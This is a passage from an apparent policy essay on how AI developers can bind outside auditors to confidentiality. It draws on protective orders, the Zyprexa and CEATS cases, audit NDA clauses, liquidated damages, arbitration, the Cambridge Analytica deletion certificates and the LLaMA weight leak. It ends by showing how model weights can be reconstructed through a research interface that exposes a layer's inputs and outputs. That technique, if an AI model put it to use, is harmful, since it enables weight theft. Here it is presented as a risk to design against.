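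Auditors have nothing like this. An evaluator can embarrass the company by publicly challenging a redaction, as Anthropic's October terms permit, but cannot ask a judge to overrule the redaction.

The opposing party can object to an expert before the expert sees any documents. OpenAI tried to keep its documents from Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist whom the newspapers had hired and who also worked for Theodora AI. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang gave him access because OpenAI had not shown that Theodora was a "meaningful competitor", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025). In a voluntary audit, a developer that objects to an auditor picks another one.

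Parties let the other side inspect their most sensitive material instead of handing it over. When authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates sued OpenAI in California, the two sides agreed on a protocol for inspecting the company's training data, and a magistrate judge adopted it. The inspectors had to work in a secure room, on a computer isolated from the internet and every other network, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and Futurism reported that no outside party had seen the data before. Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT's source code in the New York Times case.

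Under Microsoft's version, in the *Stipulated order re training date inspection protocol* (2025), inspectors who want their own analysis software on the secured computer must show that they reasonably need it, pay for the licence and deliver the software at least seven days ahead. Microsoft then installs it, and cannot unreasonably refuse approval.

These protocols are a useful precedent because the inspectors worked for OpenAI's and Microsoft's opponents, who have more reason to harm a developer than a hired auditor does. Their technical job was easier, though, because inspecting training data is mostly searching and reading, while a safety evaluator has to run a large model, look at the results and decide what to try next. Waiting a week for each new tool would use up much of a short evaluation.

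The order then limits what readers may do with the material. The Zyprexa order allowed its use "solely for the prosecution or defense of this Litigation". In the hospital's case, the Justice Department wanted to reuse documents in other cases and for law enforcement, and the hospital objected that they would be "recyclable in any future case". Developers have the same worry about evaluators who test several rival companies. The hospital's draft would let lawyers give advice based on secret documents if the advice did not reveal their specific contents, and would not protect summaries that gave only general information. Similar wording in an audit contract would let auditors disclose their conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

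A limit on how someone uses information is hard to police when the misuse happens in their head, but a judge can restrict the person's work instead. In *CEATS v. TicketNetwork*, a Texas case discussed below, the judge ordered one side to hand over a commercially valuable list. Lawyers for the other side who read the list and were also choosing companies to approach for licence fees had to stay out of that licensing work for a year (Paul, Kacedon and colleagues, 2021, *Court Sanctions a Party for Violating the Confidentiality Provision*). An equivalent for AI would bar an evaluator who had studied one developer's training methods from advising a rival on training for a year. Enforcing the bar would require proof only that she had taken the work, not that she had used the secret. It would be costly for an evaluator who depends on contracts from several developers.

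When the case ends, the readers return or destroy everything. The model order of the federal court in Northern California allows them 60 days and lets lawyers keep an archive of their own filings.

### Confidential material and AI tools

Older protective orders did not account for readers pasting secret documents into an AI system run by another company. Archie Morgan, who was suing the defence contractor V2X without a lawyer, used AI to prepare his case. V2X asked the court to add AI rules to the protective order and to make him name his AI tool. On 30 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, granted both requests in substance.

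Morgan could put confidential material into an AI tool only if the provider was bound by contract not to train on it, to limit its disclosure to others, and to let him delete it (Sidley Austin, *Generative AI in Discovery*). The judge recognised that most consumer tools would fail this test. She also held that the rule shielding a litigant's preparation from the other side covered Morgan's work with AI, but not the name of the tool he used. Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI, Protective Orders* (2026) calls the order one of the first detailed provisions of its kind.

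A federal court in Kansas went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*. It barred the use of publicly accessible AI tools on any discovery material, even documents not marked confidential. One reason was that a party can't practically retrieve a document once a model has trained on it. Sidley Austin reports that the other was that companies would hand over less and redact more if they feared that everything would end up in a public tool.

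Both reasons apply to audits. Evaluators often use a language model to sort and grade thousands of transcripts, and if the grader belongs to the audited company's competitor, samples of an unreleased model's behaviour go to that competitor's servers. The *Morgan* conditions would allow this under a business contract that ruled out training and allowed deletion. A cautious developer would prefer the Kansas approach and insist on a closed system. The *Morgan* conditions also depend on the provider's word, because neither the judge nor the person who entered the document can easily check what the provider trained on.

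### The Zyprexa leak

David Egilman, the expert in the best-documented breach, signed the kind of form described above. About 30,000 people had sued Eli Lilly over its antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, alleging that it had not adequately warned them of side effects such as obesity and diabetes. Judge Jack Weinstein, who oversaw the cases in Brooklyn, issued a protective order in August 2004 with both sides' agreement.

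In 2006 the Lanier Law Firm, which represented plaintiffs, took on Egilman, a doctor, as a consulting expert. According to Judge Weinstein's *Memorandum, Final Judgment, Order & Injunction*, Egilman changed the first form he signed so that it promised secrecy "unless release is needed to protect public health". The firm rejected this. Four days later he signed again with a smaller addition, "unless this conflicts with any other sworn statements", explaining that he might have to testify to Congress or the drug regulator. The firm accepted this version without telling Lilly and gave him access. He eventually received about half a million documents.

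Egilman wanted the *New York Times* to have some of the documents. The order let a recipient answer another court's subpoena if he first told Lilly in writing and gave it a reasonable chance to object, so Egilman needed someone to subpoena him. Alex Berenson, a *Times* reporter, put him in touch with James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who campaigned for psychiatric patients' rights. Egilman and Gottstein spoke on 28 November 2006. Gottstein had no suitable case, so he joined an unrelated one about the guardianship of an Alaskan patient, although he had no evidence that the patient took Zyprexa. Within hours he had a subpoena ordering Egilman to produce, by 20 December, his documents on 15 drugs, with Zyprexa listed in the middle.

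Egilman faxed this subpoena to Lilly's general counsel, but told neither Lilly's trial lawyers nor the firm that had hired him. On 11 December Gottstein obtained a second subpoena with an earlier deadline, and neither man told Lilly about it. Egilman began sending files the next day. On 13 December the Lanier firm instructed him not to produce anything, and he replied "Yes, Ricky", according to Eli Lilly's filing. The *Times* published its first front-page story on 17 December.

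On 15 December, the day Lilly learned of the breach, an officer of Weinstein's court ordered the documents returned. A temporary injunction in January also covered several websites. On 13 February 2007 Weinstein issued a permanent injunction ordering eight named people, including Egilman and Gottstein, to return the documents and stop spreading them. Nine other recipients had already returned theirs. He left out the websites because banning five sites out of millions would have been fruitless, and he left out Berenson because Lilly had not asked for an order against him. Weinstein also pointed out that the protective order let anyone ask him to lift the secrecy, though none of the three men had tried.

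Gottstein, who had never signed anything, appealed, arguing that a court could not restrain a stranger to its protective order. The appeals court ruled against him in August 2010. Judge Cudahy (2010), in *Eli Lilly & Co. v. James B. Gottstein*, reasoned that if courts could not stop people who knowingly help a signatory break an order, any expert could hand the documents to a friend and deal with damages later. He added that the Alaskan subpoenas presumably had no legal force in Massachusetts, where Egilman lived. Gottstein also complained that Lilly had stamped far too much as confidential. Cudahy replied that a reader who thinks a document is wrongly stamped must challenge the stamp through the order's procedure and obey it in the meantime. Gottstein (2010), in *Statement of Jim Gottstein Regarding 2nd Circuit Decision on the Zyprexa Papers*, maintained that he had acted properly.

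Egilman had already settled. Eli Lilly (2007) announced in September 2007 that he would pay $100,000, which the company would give to charity. He admitted breaking the order and choosing documents that gave an incomplete picture. In return, Lilly gave up seeking civil and criminal penalties, so the court did not use its power to jail him for contempt.

The documents stayed public. Copies were easy to find online on the day Weinstein ruled, according to *Judge Rescinds Injunction Against Wiki, Other Websites* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented one of the people he had restrained earlier. In January 2009 Lilly agreed to plead guilty to a misbranding charge and pay a $515 million criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2009). The company admitted promoting Zyprexa between 1999 and 2001 for dementia in elderly patients,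 a use the regulator had never approved. One of the *Times* stories in December 2006 had covered promotion for unapproved uses. Prosecutors could subpoena Lilly themselves, so the plea does not prove they needed the leak, but it makes it harder to dismiss the public interest that Egilman had tried to write into his form.

The order failed to deter Egilman, even though Lilly identified him almost at once and a sanction was very likely. He expected to gain publicity for the documents, and he admitted knowing that the leak would help the plaintiffs. The order did give Lilly a judge who already knew the case, a return order on the day Lilly discovered the breach, and power over people who had signed nothing. An AI developer whose auditor leaked a risk assessment would value all three. They would help much less if the auditor leaked model weights, because a court can recover copies only from people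 it can identify.

### What courts can impose on a careless expert

A person who disobeys a protective order can face two forms of contempt. Courts use civil contempt to make her comply or to compensate the other side, and it does not require proof that she meant to disobey. Criminal contempt punishes her for having disobeyed, and the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did so wilfully. Judges can also impose lesser sanctions, most often an order to pay the other side's legal fees.

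*CEATS v. TicketNetwork* involved much of that range. CEATS, which licenses ticketing patents, had sued TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace, and obtained a list of its affiliated websites. The protective order barred CEATS's managers from seeing the list. TicketNetwork sent it in an encrypted file with a "Highly Confidential" label, but the spreadsheet inside had none. More than a year after the trial, CEATS's chief executive, Milford Skane, asked two outside consultants for a "non-confidential" list of affiliates. Each sent him the protected list. He emailed it to TicketNetwork's chief executive as a starting point for settlement talks.

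The trial judge appointed forensic investigators, who contradicted Skane's claim that he had never opened the file. In 2021 the judge ordered CEATS, Skane and both consultants to pay $505,454 in legal costs. He also banned all four for 30 months from suing the marketplace and its affiliates or seeking licence fees from them. He reasoned that money alone would merely set a price on breaking a protective order.

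The appeals court set aside most of the sanctions. Judge Willett (2023), in *CEATS, Inc. v. TicketNetwork, Inc.*, held that Rule 37, the rule on discovery sanctions, reaches only parties and their lawyers. To sanction a consultant, the trial judge had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith, fair warning and a hearing. Nobody had warned the individuals that they might have to pay. The ban also required a finding of bad faith, and the trial judge had found only recklessness.

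The trial judge then found that Skane had acted in bad faith but that the consultants had not, so only Skane and CEATS faced sanctions again. In the second appeal, *CEATS, Inc. v. TicketNetwork, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit removed Skane's payment because he never had a chance to gather evidence in his own defence. It struck down the ban because the marketplace had shown only a theoretical risk of harm. The court accepted $471,220 as the basic figure for legal fees. One consultant, Brian Billett, had died after paying about $90,500, and the trial judge ordered the money returned to his estate.

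An outside auditor is more like the two consultants than like CEATS. The consultants read the other side's secret under a court order, sent it to someone the order excluded, and in the end owed nothing. In its first motion, the marketplace asked the judge to hold one of them in contempt, which might have worked better because civil contempt doesn't require bad faith. The case is still discouraging for a developer that expects a court order to make auditors careful. The requirement of real harm would hurt developers too, because they may be unable to prove any loss from a leaked training method for years.

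The investigators are the more encouraging part, because a company that suspects a leak cannot search other people's computers without a lawsuit. The judge could order such a search, and so he raised the chance of finding out who had done what.

### An audit has no lawsuit

A developer cannot get a protective order before it lets auditors in, because Rule 26(c) covers discovery in a pending case and a voluntary audit involves no case. An NDA clause that made breach contempt of court would have no effect, because private parties cannot give a court powers over themselves by contract. When the Justice Department tried to bind people outside the case, the hospital made the related argument that an agreement between the parties cannot expand a court's jurisdiction. A developer and its auditor also could not stage a friendly lawsuit to get an order, since federal courts decide only real disputes.

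If a third party sues the developer and subpoenas the auditor's papers, a protective order can cover the copies she hands over. It would not cover the originals in her office, which she got through the audit rather than through the court, but her NDA still would.

A settlement could fill the gap. Suppose California's attorney general sued a developer under SB 53 for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they settled on terms a judge approved. The judge's order could name an outside assessor, set out what she may see and publish, and require her to sign a form like Egilman's. If she leaked confidential material, she would face contempt, and a judge would rule on disputed redactions.

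American regulators have used court-approved settlements to make technology companies bring in outside assessors. The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion settlement with Facebook, which a judge approved in 2020, required the company to accept an independent privacy assessor subject to the commission's approval. Its duties fall on Facebook, however, so a settlement meant to keep an assessor from disclosing confidential information would have to bind the assessor as well.

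Court supervision can also endanger secrecy. When HSBC settled a money-laundering case, an independent monitor reported on the bank, and in 2016 the trial judge ordered a version of the report published at a customer's request. An appeals court reversed the order in 2017, but a developer could not count on the same result. The larger drawback is that this route starts with an accusation, so a developer that has done nothing wrong and wants auditors in before a launch has nobody to settle with.

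A statute could bind auditors to confidentiality without a legal dispute. The US Census Bureau already lets outside researchers use confidential records about individuals and businesses if they take an oath and accept Special Sworn Status. They then fall under the same criminal law as the bureau's own staff, with up to five years in prison for disclosure. Casper and colleagues doubted that developers could achieve this parity between outsiders and employees on their own. Congress could create a similar status for AI auditors, and prosecutors would enforce it without the developer having to sue.

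The census model would suit AI auditors poorly without careful drafting. Census researchers publish statistics and have little reason to reveal a named company's conduct, while an AI auditor's job is to report on one company. A threat of prison would make her delete doubtful sentences even faster than the $500,000 penalty in the earlier example would, unless the law protected her conclusions and her reports to authorities.

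Article 78 of the EU's AI Act imposes a milder duty of confidentiality on the authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. This should include experts the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model, but probably not a firm that a developer hires on its own initiative.

An auditor could give a regulator an undertaking to protect what she sees, and the regulator could go to court if she broke it. This seems the lightest option, since it needs neither a lawsuit nor a new crime, but it is not available for the six companies now engaging auditors under the White House Accord, because the Accord gives no regulator a role in enforcing an auditor's promise. Under the Australian statutes, an undertaking must relate to something over which the regulator already has powers, so an agency with no role in AI audits could not accept one. Undertakings also usually come from companies that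 want to end an investigation or win approval for a merger. They often oblige the company to hire an independent auditor whom the regulator approves, but the auditor's duty of secrecy still comes from her contract with the company.

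## Contracts and what they can do without a court

The companies in the Accord and their auditors have little to copy when they draft secrecy terms, because existing audit contracts are confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that even regulators rarely see them. A drafter cannot look up what compensation another developer accepted for a leak, and is unlikely to find a judgment that interprets a similar contract. Larger evaluators can get legal help. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on its agreements with the four developers in its pilot. A doctoral student testing a model on a small grant will probably accept the developer's terms as written.

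### The clauses of an audit NDA

The permitted-use clause limits the auditor to a stated purpose, such as testing one model for hacking ability during January. Hurel and colleagues' list of contractual controls also includes a ban on "distillation-style" logging of a model's answers. That ban needs careful wording because an evaluator who puts 10,000 questions to a model has to keep the answers to grade them, and the resulting file looks just like training data for a model that imitates the original. A workable clause lets the evaluator keep the log, forbids anyone to train on it and sets a date for deleting it.

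The clause should also cover AI tools. A standard NDA allows disclosure only to employees and representatives who need to know, and most leave unclear whether software counts as a recipient. Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreement Drafting Must Account for AI's Risks* (2026), by the trade-secrets lawyer Eric Ostroff, recommends settling this in the contract, on terms much like those of the *Morgan* order.

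Most audit contracts bind an organisation, but leaks come from individuals. A flow-down clause requires the organisation to impose the same duties on its staff and subcontractors, and usually makes it liable for their breaches. The developer still cannot normally sue an employee under a contract she did not sign, so some developers ask each evaluator to sign a short agreement with them directly. The developer can then sue her personally, though she is unlikely to have enough money to pay much in damages.

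METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes what flow-down involves in practice. METR sorts its information into six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers on a project know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one sessions. The policy also lists easy mistakes. A calendar entry can reveal a client on the screen outside a meeting room. Confirming that METR has no access to one model helps a listener work out which models it does have. Under the policy, staff should also avoid betting on public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge. An employment contract that merely repeated the NDA would not prevent these mistakes, so a developer gains more from a clause that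 requires training and a written policy.

An incident-notice clause gives the auditor a fixed number of hours to report a leak or a break-in. Hurel and colleagues recommend a similar deadline for evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities they discover in a model. Prompt notice gives the developer time to contain a leak, but it also requires the auditor to supply evidence against herself. METR encourages staff to flag possible lapses in a dedicated channel, and it keeps and later reviews a log of slips and near misses. If a developer could demand that log and sue over every entry, staff would stop writing in it. A contract can prevent this by limiting or waiving damages for an honest mistake that the auditor reports promptly, while keeping full liability for one that she conceals.

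The return-or-destroy clause often requires the auditor to certify in writing that she has kept nothing. Ostroff points out that an organisation whose staff pasted confidential text into a consumer AI tool cannot honestly sign, because deleting the chat history does not remove copies from the provider's logs and backups. He suggests a certificate that acknowledges any copies the signer could not reach. This is less reassuring than an unqualified one, but the developer learns where copies may remain.

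Inspection rights let the developer check the auditor's security. Hurel and colleagues want a mandatory assessment before access begins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, also says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors must show they can handle privileged access before they get it. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside accountant reports on whether security controls are suitably designed on a particular date. The report does not cover whether the controls worked over the following months.

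Checks during or after an audit are more awkward, because METR works for several competing developers. An inspector sent by one of them could see another's secrets or METR's private test questions. An independent inspector who reports only whether the auditor meets a list of requirements would avoid most of this.

SecureBio also cannot be sure that firms will keep their word. In addition to banning training, it withholds the answers to private tests and gives firms only summary scores. It says its procedures would withstand harmful misuse even if a firm broke the contract.

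A survival clause lists the terms that continue after the engagement ends. These should include the duty of secrecy, the inspection right and the duty to report incidents. Otherwise, an auditor who learns after the engagement that a stolen laptop held old transcripts may have no duty to tell anyone. To keep access from outlasting the work, Hurel and colleagues recommend expiry dates and a search for dormant evaluation accounts.

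### What the parties can do themselves

If the auditor breaks one of these clauses, the developer can take some steps on its own but needs a court for others unless the auditor cooperates.

| Step | What it depends on | When a judge becomes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| End the contract and the access | A termination clause | If the auditor sues for wrongful termination |
| Withhold payment | A fee that the developer has not yet paid | If the auditor sues for it |
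| Draw on a deposit or bond | Money or a guarantee in place before the breach | If the holder refuses to pay, or the auditor calls the forfeit a penalty |
| Accept an expert's decision | A clause naming the question and the method of choosing the expert | If the losing side ignores the decision |
| Collect an arbitration award | An arbitration clause | If the losing side does not pay |
| Obtain damages | Proof of a breach and of the loss it caused | Unless the auditor settles or agreed to arbitrate |
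| Obtain an injunction | Evidence that money would not be an adequate remedy | Always |

Withholding payment is the simplest sanction, but often a small one. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. The developer can withhold only what it still owes, and many leaks will come to light after the last invoice. SecureBio accepts no funding for some of its engagements, so the developer has no payment to withhold in those cases.

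Escrow and bonds can secure the money an auditor would owe for a breach before any breach happens. In escrow, a neutral holder such as a bank keeps the auditor's money and releases it on agreed conditions. With a bond, a surety company promises to pay the developer up to a fixed sum if the auditor breaks the contract, and then claims the money back from the auditor. If the developer could collect simply by alleging a leak, it could threaten an auditor who was about to publish criticism. The holder or surety should therefore pay only when both sides agree or a neutral person has found a breach.

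That neutral person can be an expert. In expert determination, the parties appoint a specialist to decide a narrow question and agree in advance to accept the answer. This would suit disputes over redactions, on which evaluators currently cannot get a ruling. The contract could send the disputed sentence to a specialist bound by the same NDA, who would have five working days to decide whether it reveals protected information. Meanwhile, the auditor would publish everything else. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid escalation and independent mediation for disputes about access, but a mediator can only help the parties reach agreement. An expert can decide the dispute but cannot punish disobedience as contempt, so if a developer ignored the decision, the auditor would have to sue for breach of contract.

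### Fixing the price of a leak in advance

A developer that sues for damages has to prove how much it lost, which is hard when the leak concerns a training method or an embarrassing test result. A liquidated damages clause avoids this by fixing the sum when the parties sign. Courts in the United States and England enforce such clauses unless they regard them as penalties.

Texas courts enforce an agreed sum for breach of contract only if the harm is difficult to estimate and the sum is a reasonable forecast of it. Even a clause that was reasonable at signing fails if the sum turns out to be wildly different from the real loss. In 2012 Jana Caudill, a real-estate broker, settled a lawsuit against the franchise company Keller Williams on secret terms, with damages of $10,000 for any violation. Three months after the case ended, the company described the settlement, including the amount it had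 paid her, in a document sent to about 2,000 people. She claimed $10,000 for each recipient, or $20 million. Judge Richard Posner's 2016 opinion in *Caudill v. Keller Williams Realty, Inc* (FindLaw) upheld a ruling against her. She could not name one recipient who thought less of her or one referral she had lost. The court also refused her an injunction against further disclosure, but left her free to return if a new breach did measurable harm.

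A fixed sum for each reader would be just as fragile in an audit contract, because a leaked risk assessment could reach millions of people. A clause that takes the leaker's profits instead is also risky. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a contract clause between two software firms that required whoever misused confidential information to hand over everything it gained. McGuireWoods' *Circuit court strikes down liquidated damages agreement in trade secret case* explains that the clause failed because its formula measured the wrongdoer's gain and not the other side's loss. The injured firm still kept $85,000 in nominal damages, which courts award for a breach without proof of loss. An evaluator paid by a developer's rival to pass on secrets might therefore keep most of the payment, unless the developer could prove its own loss or win a separate trade-secret claim.

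New York courts refused to enforce an agreed sum, known as liquidated damages, for a breach of confidentiality because the party demanding it had not identified any damage, according to New York Appellate Digest (2020). But such a clause can succeed because the loss is impossible to calculate. A judge awarded a company called Retiree $500,000 in liquidated damages after finding its harm "irreparable and incalculable", as reported in *Liquidated damages a permanent injunction and attorneys fees awarded* (2014). A developer whose training method had reached a competitor could argue that its loss was also incalculable.

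The relative strength of the parties can also affect who has the burden of proof. The party challenging the agreed sum usually has to show that it is a penalty. But the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland held in *Willard Packaging Company, Inc. v. Javier* that where one side is weaker and less sophisticated, the party demanding the money must show that the sum bears a rational relationship to the loss it expected. An individual red-teamer in a dispute with a frontier developer could rely on that reasoning, while METR, which has its own lawyers, would find it harder.

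English law gives the drafter more room. Under the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), a clause is a penalty only if the burden on the party who broke the contract is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other side (quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Genuine pre-estimate and legitimate interests*). In a case decided alongside it, the judges upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost no money, but it had a legitimate interest in deterring overstays. A developer's interest in having an auditor keep its secrets is stronger than an interest in freeing up parking spaces. Calling the money a deposit does not avoid the rule, since the judges noted that a forfeited deposit can also be a penalty.

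A developer is safest setting different damages for different breaches and recording how it arrived at each figure. Missing a deletion deadline might cost a few thousand dollars, and leaking a launch date much more. An honest forecast of the loss from leaked model weights could run to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than any evaluator could pay, even if a court might well accept the figure.

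### Arbitration and the people it cannot reach

Many commercial contracts send disputes to arbitration, where one or more private judges chosen by the parties make a binding award. Hearings are normally private, so a developer need not describe its leaked secret in open court. Arbitration also suits work across borders, such as an evaluator in London testing a model made in California. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries recognise awards made abroad and can refuse only on limited grounds.

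Choosing a full tribunal can take months, so several arbitration institutions offer an emergency arbitrator, who can issue temporary orders in the meantime. The International Chamber of Commerce normally appoints one within two days and expects an order within 15 days of the arbitrator receiving the file. Since 2025 the Singapore International Arbitration Centre has also let a party request a preliminary order without first notifying the other side, and the arbitrator must decide on the request within 24 hours of being appointed. An emergency arbitrator could order an evaluator to stop sharing a report, preserve her laptop and name everyone who has received a copy.

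An evaluator who disobeys an emergency arbitrator's order is not in contempt, and the arbitrator cannot have a laptop seized, so the developer has to ask a court to enforce the order. In 2013 a federal court in New York enforced an emergency arbitrator's decision against Yahoo in a dispute with Microsoft, and the UK's Arbitration Act 2025 lets English courts enforce such orders. Courts elsewhere are less consistent, partly because emergency orders are temporary and some laws provide only for the enforcement of final awards.

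Arbitrators get their power from the parties' agreement, so they have none over a journalist or rival company that isn't party to it. This is a serious gap after a leak, when someone other than the evaluator may be spreading the secret. Judge Weinstein could restrain Gottstein in the Zyprexa litigation only because there was a court order to protect, and an NDA is not a court order.

The developer would have to sue the rival under trade-secret law and show that the rival knew, or had reason to know, that the information came from a breach of confidence. A claim against a journalist in the United States would probably fail. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. The 2025 Act confirms that English courts can order third parties to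 preserve evidence or freeze assets in support of an arbitration, but this still requires going to court.

### When the auditor cannot pay

Winning an award is worth little if the auditor cannot pay it. Suppose that an evaluator has $5 million in assets and that a leak costs the developer $500 million. There is a 50% chance that the developer can trace the leak to the evaluator, and if it does, a 60% chance that it can collect. (All these figures are invented.) The contract may promise full compensation, but the most the evaluator can lose is what it owns:

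0.5 × 0.6 × $5 million = $1.5 million

The expected sanction is 0.3% of the loss. Economists of law call this the judgment-proof problem. Better detection would help little, because even if the developer could always trace the leak and collect, the sanction would be only $5 million, or 1% of the loss. A larger sum in the contract would not help at all, because the auditor could not pay it.

The gap also distorts decisions about security. Suppose a $100,000 measure would cut the yearly chance of an accidental leak from 2% to 1%. It would save the developer an expected $5 million a year, but the evaluator only 1% of $1.5 million, or $15,000. An evaluator that considered only its own finances would not buy it. METR and others plainly consider more than their finances, because they care about their reputation and mission, but the contract adds little to that motivation.

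Insurance can supply more money. If the evaluator had a $50 million policy that paid whenever the developer traced a leak to the evaluator, and the chance of tracing a leak were 50%, the developer could expect to recover $25 million after a leak, or 5% of its loss. With a 2% yearly chance of a leak, the insurer would expect to pay out 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million = $500,000 a year, and would charge more than that. The premium could take the entire fee of a small evaluator doing one basic audit a year, whereas a firm doing ten could spread the cost.

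An insurer also has to be willing to sell the policy. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. Losing an unreleased model is closer to the data breaches that insurers already cover, but they have few past leaks by auditors to base a price on. Insurers also commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing by the people they insure, so a policy written for accidents might pay nothing if an auditor sold secrets.

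Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, since someone else pays for a mistake. Insurers limit this by making the customer pay the first part of each loss and by requiring security measures before offering cover. For an AI evaluator, those conditions could matter more than the payout.

A bond or escrow deposit makes collection more certain but does not increase the evaluator's assets. If the evaluator put $1 million of its $5 million in escrow, the expected sanction would rise from $1.5 million to 0.5 × ($1 million + 0.6 × $4 million) = $1.7 million. With all its assets in escrow, the sanction would reach $2.5 million, still only 0.5% of the loss, and the evaluator would have no money to operate. A surety company could guarantee more, but it would expect the evaluator to repay it, so it would be reluctant to guarantee far more than the evaluator owns. Large deposits would also keep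 out academics and small nonprofits, leaving audits to big firms that sell developers other services.

The remaining option is for the developer to bear most of the risk openly. It already bears nearly all of it in this example, whatever the contract provides. The developer also decides how much to show, knows best what the secret is worth and can usually protect it most cheaply. Hurel and colleagues list liability waivers and safe harbours for good-faith research among their contractual controls. Brundage and colleagues would make safe harbours conditional on the auditor following established best practices, to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable. A sensible contract would cap an evaluator's liability for honest mistakes if she had taken the agreed precautions, but would not cap it for a deliberate leak.

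The developer can then pay for care. It could make the last $200,000 of the fee payable only after an independent inspector confirms that the $100,000 security measure is in place. The evaluator would gain by installing it, even if it has few assets. A fine for skipping the measure would be weaker, since a New York court might refuse to enforce it if no leak had followed. English courts also distinguish a payment earned by meeting a condition from a penalty for breach, though the UK Supreme Court has warned that they look at a term's substance, not its label.

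Confidentiality contracts work fairly well for a training method or a launch date, where a leak would hurt the company that chose the auditor, but they work badly for model weights, because a leak would also hurt the public, which has no say in the contract.

### Facebook and the certificates of deletion

Facebook's dealings with Cambridge Analytica show how little a written assurance protects data if nobody checks compliance. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality-quiz app to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook then let apps collect data about users' friends too, so he obtained data on up to 87 million people, by the company's later estimate. Like an outside auditor, Kogan held sensitive data under contractual terms. Facebook's terms forbade him to sell the data or pass it to data brokers,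 but he gave it to an affiliate of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Facebook learned of the transfer from the *Guardian* in December 2015, removed the app and demanded that everyone holding the data delete it. Cambridge Analytica told the company in January 2016 that it had deleted the data. Kogan signed a certificate of deletion in June 2016, and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed one in April 2017. Christopher Wylie, a former employee who had also held the data, received a form in August 2016. He later said that he only had to tick a box, sign the form and send it back.

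Facebook could have done more without going to court. Sandy Parakilas, who handled data breaches by app developers at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, told a British parliamentary committee that the company's policies gave it the right to audit a developer's data storage. He could not remember a single physical audit in his 16 months in the job. Kogan told the same committee that Facebook's policy wasn't really its policy, since the company did not enforce it. The argument was self-serving, but an auditor who saw that nobody ever used the inspection clause might reason the same way.

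The first forensic check came more than two years after the breach became public. In March 2018 Facebook suspended Kogan, Wylie and Cambridge Analytica, after hearing that some of the data still existed. The *New York Times* reported seeing a set of the raw data. On 19 March investigators hired by Facebook entered Cambridge Analytica's London office, but they left that evening at the request of the UK's Information Commissioner, who wanted to search it herself. Her staff did so four days later, with a warrant.

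Facebook received most of the penalties. The Information Commissioner fined it £500,000, the maximum under the law at the time, partly because it had not made sure after December 2015 that the people holding the data had deleted it. In 2019 Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion. It paid the Securities and Exchange Commission another $100 million for telling investors that user data might be misused when it already knew of a real case. Kogan and Nix settled with the Federal Trade Commission and had to delete any data they still held. Cambridge Analytica announced in May 2018 that it was closing and starting insolvency proceedings, so a claim against it for damages would have recovered very little.

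## Controlling what auditors can reach and take away

Facebook's certificates of deletion were worth little because Kogan and Cambridge Analytica already had the data on their own computers. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its secrets on machines it controls and letting auditors work there. This kind of access control makes some breaches impossible and leaves records that help trace others, without relying on a judge or on the auditor's ability to pay damages.

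### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta, formerly Facebook, took a similar risk with its language model LLaMA, which came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, government and industry could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved downloaded the weights under a licence that barred commercial use.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread over BitTorrent, where people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so Meta had no central copy to remove. The company sent takedown requests to websites, but by mid-March hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In a June letter quoted by Hurel and colleagues, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta had released the model without restricting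 access to it.

Meta vetted the people who received its first LLaMA model, but it sent them files that any of them could copy, so only the licence protected the model after that. The model leaked, and Meta apparently never named the person responsible. In July 2023, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

Auditors need to run tests on a model, but few need a copy of it. A developer can allow testing in several ways without giving them one.

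### Testing through a restricted interface

The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor send instructions over a network. Ordinary customers already do this with text. A research interface adds deeper operations, such as fine-tuning the model, reading its activations, or changing them partway through a run to see how its behaviour shifts. In one variant, the developer gives the auditor a mock model and mock data in the same format as the real ones. The auditor develops tests freely on the mock-up, then submits the code for the developer's system to run on the real model.

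An interface that never releases weights can still reveal them. Inside a model, a layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a grid of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. Suppose that *x* has 4,096 numbers and the interface shows the auditor both *x* and *y*. After 4,096 independent readings she can line them up as the columns of two grids, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

*W* = *YX*⁻¹

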